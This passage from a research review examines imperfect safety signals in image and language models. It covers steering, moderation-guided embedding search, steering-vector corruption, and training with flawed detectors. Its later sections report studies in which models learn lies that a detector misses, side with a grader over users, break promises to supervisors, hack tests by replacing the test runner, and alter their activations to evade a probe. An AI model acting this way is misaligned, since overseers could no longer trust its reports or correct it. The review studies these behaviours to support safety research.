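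The two columns on the right also compare two proxies under the same method, which the earlier experiments didn't do. The vision-language model, which is much larger, left less nudity than the other proxy on three of the four prompt sets and about as much on the fourth. It affected ordinary pictures slightly more.

The method did far worse on Stable Diffusion 3. With CLIP as the guide, FID nearly doubled, from 29.04 to 56.26, although the CLIP score fell only from 32.01 to 31.26. Tan and colleagues call this a slight degradation, which understates it. They also report that their method sometimes adds fine-grained texture to steered pictures, and they suspect that steering takes the image off the path the generator normally follows. Steering through the embedding is supposed to avoid this kind of error. On the same generator, embedding guidance against violence raised FID only from 53.70 to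 54.91, measured on 1,000 captions. The targets, detectors and sample sizes differ, but this is the clearest hint outside Na and colleagues' own comparison that steering through the embedding harms image quality less than steering the image directly.

### Sampling and fine-tuning against a reward

Researchers who optimize pictures for beauty have studied overoptimization more thoroughly than safety researchers have. In their cross-reward test, one learned score is the proxy being optimized and others are used to grade the results. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test as a quantitative measure for fine-tuned image generators. In the paper's experiments, when Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned with standard methods to raise an aesthetic score, its pictures converged on similar styles, backgrounds and lighting, and scored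 lower on a separate measure of human preference.

DDPO, a standard method, learned faster with more frequent updates but also overoptimized more. Zhang and colleagues reduced overoptimization with TDPO, which estimates a reward for every denoising step instead of only for the finished picture. Periodically resetting the active neurons in the network that estimates these rewards reduced overoptimization further, and did so more effectively than a KL penalty.

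Lee and colleagues ran a similar test that included DAS, a sampling method published in 2025. DAS uses sequential Monte Carlo to develop a group of candidate pictures together. At intervals it copies the promising candidates and drops the others, using weights that aim to make the final pictures follow the exponentially reweighted distribution. It doesn't change the generator's parameters. All methods optimized the aesthetic score on 40 simple prompts about animals, and ImageReward, a model of human preferences, graded the pictures.

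| Method | Aesthetic score (proxy) | ImageReward (grader) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO (reinforcement learning) | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| TDPO (reinforcement learning) | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DRaFT (fine-tuning by reward gradient) | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAS (sampling) | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV (search, then fine-tuning) | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |

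DRaFT and DAS reached the same proxy score, but DRaFT's grades were well below the base model's, while DAS's were above them. DAS also kept all of the base model's diversity. Output correction can therefore greatly increase a flawed score without overoptimization, at least for this proxy. The gap in grades between DRaFT and DAS is large but uncertain, because there were only three runs and DRaFT's grades had a standard deviation of 0.64.

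The result fits the Gaussian test, where a crude approximation caused roughly half of data guidance's loss. Sequential Monte Carlo can correct for such approximations but not for errors in the proxy, so DAS would still keep nudes that a detector misses.

Fine-tuning can pass this test too. Lee and colleagues' own method, DAV, alternates between searching for high-scoring pictures and training the generator on the ones it finds. It had the highest proxy score in the table without falling below the base model on ImageReward. Its training objective rewards the generator for covering all the kinds of pictures found, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one kind.

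The nearest equivalent for safety is *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a reward built on a CLIP-style model. One version of the reward only penalized pictures for matching unsafe prompts. It cut NudeNet's average unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.018 but ruined the pictures, raising FID from 90.91 to 167.49. A picture of nothing recognizable doesn't match an unsafe prompt, so it gets a good reward.

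Kumar and colleagues' main method shifts an unsafe prompt's text embedding toward safe descriptions and rewards pictures that match the shifted embedding. This lowered the unsafe score further, to 0.002, with an FID of 98.52. The comparison with the penalty version isn't perfectly clean, because only the main method also trained on harmless prompts, 7,000 in total. On COCO captions, the main method still raised FID from 37.35 to 52.28, which they attribute mostly to training with synthetic pictures.

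They also tested their models on harms that the training hadn't targeted. On a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, two versions trained against nudity ranked in opposite order on nudity and on inappropriate content overall, so choosing by the nudity count alone would have meant picking the wrong one. NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts in the base model's pictures, 31 in the main version's, and 15 in those of a second version whose reward used only unsafe descriptions. But Q16 flagged 33.4% of the second version's pictures as inappropriate, compared with 18.1% of the main version's. On harassment prompts, the second version was slightly worse than the base model, at 39.6% against 37.5%.

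### Conflicts between harm categories

SLD and SAFREE use a list of keywords to avoid as their safety signal, rather than a detector. By default, the list combines seven categories of harm, from hate to illegal activity. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) changed this list without changing the methods. Unlike Na and colleagues' experiment, this one therefore makes the signal worse in a controlled way, for one method that acts on the image and one that acts on the text embedding.

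The experiments used 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.5. NudeNet graded the images from the sexual prompts, and Q16 graded those from the violent prompts. The table gives the percentage of images graded harmful.

| Keywords used | Sexual prompts, SLD | Sexual prompts, SAFREE | Violent prompts, SLD | Violent prompts, SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 67.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
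| Matching category | 3.2 | 32.6 | 6.2 | 22.0 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 63.0 | 13.6 | 26.6 |
| Illegal activity only | 64.6 | 67.6 | 18.6 | 31.0 |
| Hate only | 72.4 | 72.6 | 34.6 | 41.0 |

Merging the categories severely weakened protection against sexual content. SLD kept only 29% of the reduction it achieved with the matching keywords, and SAFREE kept 12%. On violent prompts, both kept about 85%. Acting on the text embedding did not help SAFREE keep more of its protection than SLD. SLD left fewer harmful pictures in almost every case, though Xiang and colleagues ran it at its strongest setting. It also damaged ordinary pictures more, with an FID of 52.1 against 43.8 for SAFREE.

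The cause seems to be that the categories point in different directions, which partly cancel when a method combines them. If seven directions were perpendicular and equally strong, the component of their sum along any one of them would be only 38% of the sum's length. Xiang and colleagues measured the real directions during generation and found that some opposed each other and that the conflicts changed from step to step. On sexual prompts, the merged direction retained little of the sexual one.

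Xiang and colleagues also argue that reducing one harm can increase another, but the evidence for this is weaker. Steering away from hate raised the rate of sexual pictures from 67.2% to 72.4% with SLD and to 72.6% with SAFREE, which is about 26 extra pictures out of 500. With a longer and more detailed keyword list, the increase with SLD shrank to 0.2 points, and on Stable Diffusion 3 it disappeared. The merged list never did worse than no steering, but it much more consistently reduced harm less than the matching category did. On Stable Diffusion 3, for example, 18.2% of the pictures for sexual prompts were harmful with the merged list, compared with 7.8% with the matching category and 51.0% without steering.

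How a method combines categories may matter as much as where it acts. Tan and colleagues combine the forbidden words in their CLIP guide with a soft maximum, so one strongly matching word dominates the score. They used it to block up to nine celebrities at once and report that pictures of other celebrities stayed recognizable. However, one version of CLIP guided these pictures and another graded them, so the guide and the grader may share errors.

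At each denoising step, Xiang and colleagues pick the one category whose direction is closest to the prompt's current direction and steer away from only that category. On a benchmark of 3,443 prompts, this cut SLD's rate of harmful pictures from 25.2% to 9.8% with almost no change in image quality. SAFREE's rate fell only from 41.5% to 37.5%. They also tried having GPT‑4o choose SLD's category from the prompt once at the start. That worked nearly as well on the same benchmark, at 12.3%, but on another set of prompts it did worse than the merged list, at 20.1% against 15.7%. They attribute this partly to ambiguous prompts that GPT‑4o put in the wrong category, a mistake that then lasted for the whole generation.

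## Run-time experiments on prompt embeddings and activations in language models

Embedding guidance for images follows the gradient of a detector's score back to the prompt. This is harder with a language model, because sampling words breaks the chain of derivatives and the scorer may be a remote service that returns only numbers. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, get around both problems by estimating the gradient from trial and error. Their proxy is OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. Let $\Phi(X)$ be the highest of these scores for the response that the model writes when the prompt has embedding $X$. The method works as follows:

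1. Generate a response and score it. If $\Phi(X)$ is below 0.1, stop.
2. Make $N$ copies of the embedding, add small random noise $\mu U_i$ to each, and score the response to each copy.
3. Estimate the gradient from the differences in score, and move the embedding a fixed distance against it.
4. If the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the original has fallen below a limit, pull the new one back to the limit.
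5. Repeat up to ten times.

The estimate in the third step is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i,$$

so each update moves the embedding toward noisy copies that scored lower and away from those that scored higher.

The table shows how many prompts led to responses that the service flagged as harmful. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests that are disguised, for instance as role-play, while HarmBench contains direct ones.

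| Model | WildJailbreak, 2,000 prompts, before → after | HarmBench, 400 prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 |

Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that Gemma's embedding is too small, or its safety training too limited, for a harmless response to be nearby. They think the method amplifies a model's existing safety training but can't fully replace it.

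### The score as both target and measure

The same moderation service guides the search and grades the outcome, as NudeNet did in the nudity tests, so these results don't show robustness to the service's errors. The search stops once the score is below 0.1, so a count of zero mostly means that the score always fell below that threshold.

If small changes to a prompt still produced harmful answers 80% of the time, and the service missed a random 10% of these, a search that continued until an answer passed would end on a harmful one 29% of the time. The results would still show no flagged responses. The real figure is probably lower, since models with safety training tend either to comply or to refuse, and a refusal is harmless. But Saglam and Kalogerias didn't check the answers with a second classifier or with people. They also generated only 128 tokens per response, so they would have missed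 any harm that comes later in a longer answer.

On 210 disguised but harmless prompts, the average moderation score didn't rise for any model. The score is a poor measure of whether the answers stayed useful, because a needless refusal also scores low. Most answers probably didn't change, since the method leaves alone any answer that initially scores below 0.1. As with the image methods, a threshold limits the damage from weak false alarms but doesn't help when the safety signal misses a harm.

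The cosine limit is less of a safeguard than it seems, because a small change in the embedding can cause a large change in the output. Every optimized vector was still closest to its original token, so the prompt would read the same if converted back to text, yet the model's behaviour changed completely. If a prompt that got a harmful answer 99% of the time now gets a refusal 99% of the time, the output distribution has moved by at least 4.5 nats, about as far as best-of-256 can move it.

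It's also unclear how much the method depends on the gradient. Eight noisy copies were enough for every model, and on Llama even one gave a usable direction. But a 50-token prompt has about 205,000 coordinates in Llama's embedding, so for a smooth score, an estimate from eight random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.006 with the true gradient. The method may work mainly by trying nearby prompts and moving toward those that already produce a refusal. If so, it resembles best-of-n over prompts more than gradient descent, and random errors in the direction hardly matter. The paper doesn't compare the method with random steps under the same stopping rule, which would be a useful control.

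Saglam and Kalogerias tried increasing the harm score instead of lowering it, as would happen if the signal had the wrong sign. In early experiments, this didn't produce meaningfully harmful text. Their explanation is that the models' ordinary answers already score low, so the differences between noisy copies are mostly noise, and that safety training has surrounded these answers with a wide region of refusals. This is encouraging, but they give no figures, and the result doesn't show what would happen with a signal that is right about most harms but misses one.

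Saglam and Kalogerias compared their method with three other defences on Llama. One of these, AdaSteer, computes safety directions from a small set of calibration examples and adds them to the activations. It reduced flagged responses on WildJailbreak from 218 to 85 but raised them on HarmBench from 17 to 22. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute such failures to attacks that differ from the calibration examples. The comparison favours their method because it is the only one of the four that optimizes the score used for grading.

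### Optimizing a reusable instruction

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, also optimize embeddings, but they grade the results separately. They adjust the embeddings of a safety instruction that the model reads before every request. Their proxy is an internal measure of how strongly the instruction acts on the model. If $a$ is the activation at the last token of the request without the instruction, and $a'$ is the activation with it, the proxy is

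$$\lambda = \frac{\langle a', a\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

The optimization raises $\lambda$ on harmful requests and keeps it near 1 on harmless ones, so the instruction has little effect on them. A weight $\rho$ determines how much the harmless requests count. A stronger language model then judges whether Gemma 3 1B complied with or refused each held-out test request.

With $\rho$ at 5 or below, the model complied with fewer than 2% of harmful requests but refused more than half of the harmless ones. A moderate weight reduced both error rates. The best version reduced compliance with harmful requests from 13.8% to about 10%, and refusals of harmless requests from 19.6% to about 15.6%. Of the 11 versions that did better than the original instruction during development, ten also did better on the test set.

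When Dherin and colleagues gave the optimization more freedom by adjusting every embedding of a longer instruction, the result overfitted the development prompts and refused more harmless test requests. Adjusting only a short suffix, or penalizing large changes, reduced this effect. Such overfitting would affect every user who sends a request, whereas an error in test-time safety alignment affects only the prompt at hand.

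### From two averages to a steering vector

Both of these methods search for an input that scores well. The usual steering vector, a difference between two average activations, involves no search. A developer computes it from pairs of responses to the same prompts, one showing a trait and one without it:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}.$$

The wrong signal here is a faulty set of examples. Random differences between examples largely cancel, because the error in an average of $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 800 pairs, the error is about 1/28 of the variation between single examples. But if the responses with the trait are also consistently longer, $v$ will contain a direction for length, no matter how many such examples the developer collects.

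Averaging also protects against rare flaws. One bad pair among 800 contributes 1/800 of the average, so it barely changes the vector unless its activations are extreme. Best-of-n would select a candidate with an equally rare flaw if the proxy scored it highly enough.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested how much bad training data steering can tolerate. For each of six behaviours, such as seeking power or resisting correction, they computed vectors from 800 pairs and tested them on multiple-choice questions made from the other 200. They measured how far steering shifted the model's preference toward the answer that shows the behaviour. They then corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs by replacing them with random characters, swapping the labels within a pair, or substituting pairs from a different behaviour.

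The formula for $v$ predicts the effect of each kind of corruption. Let $\varepsilon$ be the corrupted share and $w$ the vector for the substituted behaviour. The last row of the table assumes that $v$ and $w$ have equal length and a cosine similarity of −0.67, the value for one pair of behaviours in the study.

| Corruption | Expected vector | At 20% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | $(1-\varepsilon)v$ | 80% of full length | 60% of full length |
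| Swapped labels | $(1-2\varepsilon)v$ | 60% of full length | 20% of full length |
| Another behaviour | $(1-\varepsilon)v + \varepsilon w$ | 68% of full length, turned by 13° | 45% of full length, turned by 42° |

Random text shortened the steering vector but barely changed its direction, and it had little effect on steering. Swapped labels shortened the vector much more, also with almost no change in direction, and noticeably weakened steering when more than about 20% of the pairs were swapped. Pairs for another behaviour changed both length and direction and harmed steering the most. In most cases, corrupting 10–20% of the pairs had little effect of any kind. In a separate test, Anderson and colleagues rotated the vector by chosen angles and found that steering still worked after moderate rotations.

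The first two kinds of corruption shorten the steering vector, so steering has less effect and the model stays closer to its original behaviour. Anderson and colleagues chose the steering strength with clean data and kept it fixed. They note that adjusting the strength afterwards could offset nearly all the damage from swapped labels. But the developer would need trustworthy test questions to do so.

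Some methods rescale every vector to a standard length, which removes this protection. A rescaled vector pushes at full strength in roughly the right direction when 40% of the labels are swapped, and at full strength in the wrong direction when 60% are swapped. Without rescaling, the vector from the 60% case would push the wrong way with only a fifth of its normal force.

### Unwanted traits and robust averages

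Substituted pairs can also add the other behaviour to the model. When the two behaviours pointed in roughly opposite directions, corruption weakened the intended one and strengthened the other. When the directions were similar, the intended behaviour sometimes became stronger, but so did the other one. A developer who tests only the intended behaviour could miss the added one, and Anderson and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this. The effect was less consistent in the two larger models they tested, where the other behaviour sometimes did not become stronger.

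Training on about 8,000 pairs instead of 800 made the results vary less between runs, but corruption still did about as much harm, as one would expect from a consistent error.

Anderson and colleagues got better results when they replaced the ordinary mean with an estimator by Lee and Valiant, which finds the central part of the data and gives less weight to points further from it. The results matched those from clean data when up to 30% of the data was random text, and came close when labels were swapped, except at 40%. The estimator also removed most of the effect of pairs for an opposing behaviour. It was unreliable when the pairs were for a similar behaviour, and in one case it treated the genuine examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to the unwanted behaviour. Most of the other robust averages they tried hardly differed from the ordinary mean.

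All of these tests corrupt individual pairs, but a dataset can also mislead when every label is correct. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) took ten concepts from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, and built two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed each vector as the average activation for a concept minus the average over all concepts. The benchmark gives a single score from 0 to 2 for how well a response expresses the concept, answers the instruction and reads. This score fell from 0.565 with the mixed set to 0.306 with the set dominated by one topic.

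The skewed vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the overrepresented topic, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. When Xenos and colleagues removed this component using topic labels, the score rose to 0.583, slightly above its value with balanced data, so the topic had caused essentially all of the loss. Robust averaging probably wouldn't fix this, because it relies on the centre of the data, which the overrepresented topic has skewed.

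Their own method reached 0.543 on the skewed data without using topic labels. It keeps only the part of the vector that lies along the leading eigenvectors of

$$S_{\text{target}} - r\,\bar S_{\text{other}},$$

where the matrices describe how activations for the target concept and for the other concepts spread around the overall average, and $r$ sets how strongly to suppress what they share. Topics vary among the other concepts' examples as well, so the method treats topic as irrelevant. It would have no such reason to remove a quirk that appears only in the target's examples. The test is also small, and its purpose was to show this method's strengths.

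### Side effects of steering

Steering can change more than the developer wants, even when the safety signal is correct. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods of bringing a given concept into a model's answers, using two Gemma 2 models and up to 500 concepts. They measured how well each method worked, along with eleven possible side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, resistance to attacks and other qualities.

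Side effects generally grew with steering strength. One of the strongest methods was a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitation technique, which varies the steering from token to token. On the larger model, it raised the expression of concepts by 1.30 points on a 2-point scale, while the eleven other measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. Methods that learn a vector by training usually balanced steering strength and side effects better than methods that compute one directly from activations, such as by taking the difference between two averages.

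Weak steering sometimes improved qualities that it wasn't meant to affect. These gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues flipped the vector's sign, which suggests that the direction for one concept overlaps with directions for other qualities. If the changes were just damage from disturbing the activations, they wouldn't depend on the sign.

The side effects were often worse in languages that the steering data didn't cover. With most methods, the smaller model still expressed the concept about as well in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English. But for 11 of 13 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, answers lost more relevance to the question in the other languages than in English. A developer who only checks whether the intended behaviour carries over would miss this loss of relevance.

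Side effects matter more when the signal is wrong, because a vector triggered by a false alarm on an ordinary request damages the response without making it safer. When the problem is real, the damage at least comes with some gain in safety.

More serious harm can occur when the vector comes from flawed training. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, studied vectors that capture how a model's activations change after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code. When they added these vectors to the original models, all six models they tested gave harmful answers on many unrelated subjects, and did so more often than the fine-tuned models. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the harm comes from what these vectors encode rather than from steering itself.

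Strong steering with these vectors made the text incoherent, and the measured rate of harmful answers fell because the test counted only coherent ones. On a plot of that rate against steering strength, the model could appear to recover. The results also limit what one can conclude from Anderson and colleagues' experiments, which mainly measured the intended and substituted behaviours and performance on a short knowledge test, because a vector could pass these checks and still change how a model behaves elsewhere.

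### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

A few studies compare all three approaches on the same tasks. They give each method a correct description of what to do, so they show how much each one disturbs a model but not how it performs when the signal is wrong.

*AxBench*, which used 500 concepts, set the pattern for later experiments. According to its subtitle, even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, each of which can serve as a steering vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this. When they chose and labelled the features with supervision, these vectors performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. The earlier poor results may therefore have come partly from choosing the wrong feature for a concept, an error in the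 signal rather than a weakness of steering.

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with their broader set of measures. The table gives results for English prompts on the smaller model. Concept expression, relevance and fluency each have a 2-point scale.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost per point of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
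| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Imitating a prompt, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Difference of two averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

Some loss of relevance is unavoidable because the task asks the model to bring in a concept even where it doesn't belong, but prompting lost much less relevance for each point it gained. On both models, no activation steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without larger side effects overall. This result didn't depend on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in over 99% of them no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, the figure was still about 90%.

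The steering methods also had an advantage in the table because Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using scores from the same prompts, while prompting had a single setting. The result for full fine-tuning is less certain than the others because it covers only 13 concepts instead of 50.

In a review of earlier research, Ostermann and colleagues rated steering as specific, meaning that it improves a chosen behaviour with little effect on others. Given these results, that rating looks too generous. Steering's clearer advantage is that a developer can adjust its strength continuously and produce stronger effects than a prompt does, though with more side effects.

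Prompting doesn't always work better than steering. Xenos and colleagues compared their projected vectors with a short instruction on three models, without fine-tuning. Prompting did better on the concepts from *AxBench* (1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma 2 9B, for example), but steering did better on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. On Gemma, the instruction reduced a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 79.5 to 71.9, while steering raised it to 92.2. However, they tuned the steering settings for each concept and used a simple instruction. Human raters confirmed the automatic judge's ranking of the steering methods, but they didn't rate any prompted answers.

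In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the projected vectors and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. With the simple difference of averages, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. A prompt's influence can fade as a conversation grows longer, while the vector acts on every new token, so errors in the vector would also persist.

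## Training experiments with imperfect detectors and rewards

Unlike a fixed steering vector, a model in training changes in response to what a detector misses, because each update makes the outputs the detector didn't flag more likely. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested when training with a detector makes models honest and when it produces models whose lies the detector misses.

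Their dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains some background facts, a question about them, and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. Cundy and Gleave imagine a company whose cheap labellers prefer a lie if they don't recognize it. A lie detector sends suspicious answers to expensive labellers, who always recognize lies. The detector is a logistic regression that reads one layer's activations in Llama 3.1 8B, and Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the data. It affects training only through the labels, which follow these rewards:

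| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | +2 |
| Truthful answer | +1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

A labeller's chance of preferring an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so labellers prefer a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time. By the same formula, they prefer a caught lie to the truth 12% of the time, although the paper gives this figure as 5%.

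Cundy and Gleave varied the detector's hit rate, the share of lies it catches, and trained models with either GRPO or DPO. In GRPO, which is on-policy, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and the update makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. DPO is off-policy, so the model learns from fixed pairs of answers in the dataset instead of writing its own during training.

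Models trained with GRPO were mostly honest at high hit rates, but they lied in over 85% of their answers once the hit rate fell below about 70%. For example, they lied 8% of the time after training with a 95% hit rate and 93% of the time with a 57% hit rate. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the hit rate fell and stayed under 25% at realistic hit rates. A DPO model trained with an 82% hit rate lied 15% of the time.

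### Exploration and the KL penalty

The cliff comes much earlier than one would expect from the average payoff of a lie. If the detector catches a share $h$ of lies, and the model can't tell which, a lie earns on average

$$2(1-h) - h = 2 - 3h.$$

The average lie earns more than the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if the hit rate $h$ is below one third. At a hit rate of 0.7, it earns −0.1. GRPO models lied anyway because they had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector misses, so their lies were very likely to go undetected.

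On-policy training lets the model learn to fool the detector because it tries many answers and learns which ones score well. DPO gives the model one pair of answers per question, which makes it hard to learn what fools the detector. The model can still learn how often labellers prefer lies overall, which would explain why lying increases gradually as the hit rate falls.

The KL penalty matters most when the detector is mediocre. At a hit rate of about 68%, GRPO models lied undetected about 90% of the time when the penalty's coefficient was below 0.05, and lying fell toward zero as the coefficient rose. At a hit rate of about 91%, the coefficient made much less difference. It made no significant difference to DPO. The penalty helps here because it keeps the model close to a fairly honest starting point, so it would help little if the model already lied before this training. Cundy and Gleave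 doubt that such strong penalties are practical for training frontier reasoning models, whose developers use ever smaller coefficients.

The two hit rates in this comparison correspond to false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%. A company that sets the threshold very high to save money on reviews could therefore push the hit rate below the point where results sharply worsen, even though the detector is good enough to avoid this.

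Improving the reward model doesn't solve the problem. When Cundy and Gleave used GRPO with a reward model that had learned the exact reward values, the models generally lied more at the same detector hit rate. The detector's mistakes are in the labels, so a reward model that fits the labels more closely also reproduces more of the detector's blind spots.

These results all come from one dataset and from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend with model size. The dataset also doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so the experiments don't show whether DPO lowers the quality of answers when it makes the model honest.

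### Training that teaches models to please the grader

A model could learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is more general than learning to get past one detector. It is also hard to measure, because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one when the grader rewards the right thing.

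To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use that style. The documents have to include someone whose preference conflicts with the grader's, because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

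They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the difference between the copies changed much less.

In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

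| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

With a grader that rewards honesty, the late checkpoint would look more honest than the early one, but it would behave far worse if the grader were wrong. A second test that put the model under pressure to falsify reports showed the same pattern.

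The trend was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. The results also don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

Models that others had trained to hack rewards also became more sensitive to the grader, though by very different amounts. On one coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

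Reward-seeking also affects how a model reads its input. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asks a checkpoint from late in training for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answers 4. So training on outputs can make a model easier to mislead through its prompt.

### Penalties and screening with imperfect monitors

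In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compare monitors whose errors are random with monitors whose errors the model can exploit. They trained the small language model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. A program earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The environment has a loophole that lets the model's code replace the function that runs the tests. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking.

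A monitor can affect training in two main ways: a penalty lowers the reward of any answer the monitor flags, and screening leaves flagged answers out of the update. An earlier version of the benchmark, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, also included inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt. The results below come from preliminary runs of this comparison in the coding environment, with three runs per setting. The probe is a classifier that reads the model's activations.

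| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 79% of test answers hacked |
| Perfect monitor, penalty | About 0% |
| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% |
| Monitor with 90% accuracy, penalty | 15% on average; one run learned to hack |
| Probe, penalty | 0%; no run learned to hack |
| Probe, screening | One run learned to hack |
| Judge, screening | Two runs learned to hack |
| Inoculation prompting | Modest protection, very different between runs |

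Penalties suppressed hacking better than screening did, but when the monitor was inaccurate, they did more damage to the model's programming ability. A mistaken penalty teaches the model to avoid something harmless, whereas mistaken screening only wastes one answer. Screening can fail when the monitor flags too many answers. In one run it removed more than half of them, so the few hacks it missed dominated the updates.

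The later experiments used ten runs per setting, and the probe did much worse in them, probably mainly because of its training data. The first probe was trained on examples of this loophole, while the later one was trained on other datasets, as a developer's probe would have to be if the developer didn't know about the loophole in advance. When the penalties came from this probe or from a judge, the model still learned to hack in most runs.

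Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping the correct labels. Those at 90% and 70% did at least as well as the real monitors, even when the real ones had scored higher before training. The model can't learn to escape the penalty by exploiting random errors, because nothing it writes makes them more likely.

The rewards show how accurate such a monitor has to be. Let $a$ be its accuracy and $s$ the share of problems that the model solves honestly, and suppose that the penalty is 3 and all code compiles. The average rewards are

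$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a), \qquad \text{hack: } 3.5 - 3a.$$

Honest attempts earn more than hacks if $s > 2(1-a)$. With 90% accuracy, the model needs to solve over 20% of the problems, and with 70% accuracy, over 60%. Wong and colleagues estimate that it was solving about 35% when hacking began to spread. With the 90% monitor, an honest attempt was then worth 1.25 and a hack 0.8. With the 70% monitor, an honest attempt would be worth 0.65 and a hack 1.4, so hacking would earn more. Random errors are safer than exploitable ones, but they can still give the wrong behaviour a higher reward.

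By the same calculation, a real monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% needs a hit rate of at least 70%. This matches the lie detector's threshold only by coincidence, since the rewards are different. A monitor may meet this requirement before training and fail it later. In the first three runs with the judge, its accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers, so grading with a second judge may not reveal that the first has failed.

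Accuracy before training also didn't predict which judges would stay accurate during it. Four judges performed about equally on a fixed test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Models trained with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Lyu and colleagues had likewise found that a judge's test accuracy poorly predicts whether a model will exploit it.

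### How strong the monitor's signal should be

A stronger signal from the monitor suppressed hacking more, but it also created more pressure to evade the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured the signal's strength as the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward. When penalties were weak, the model learned to hack despite them, without having to evade the monitor. At the strongest setting, with twice the normal weight and a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of the runs collapsed. These models gave only wrong answers, while their activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score.

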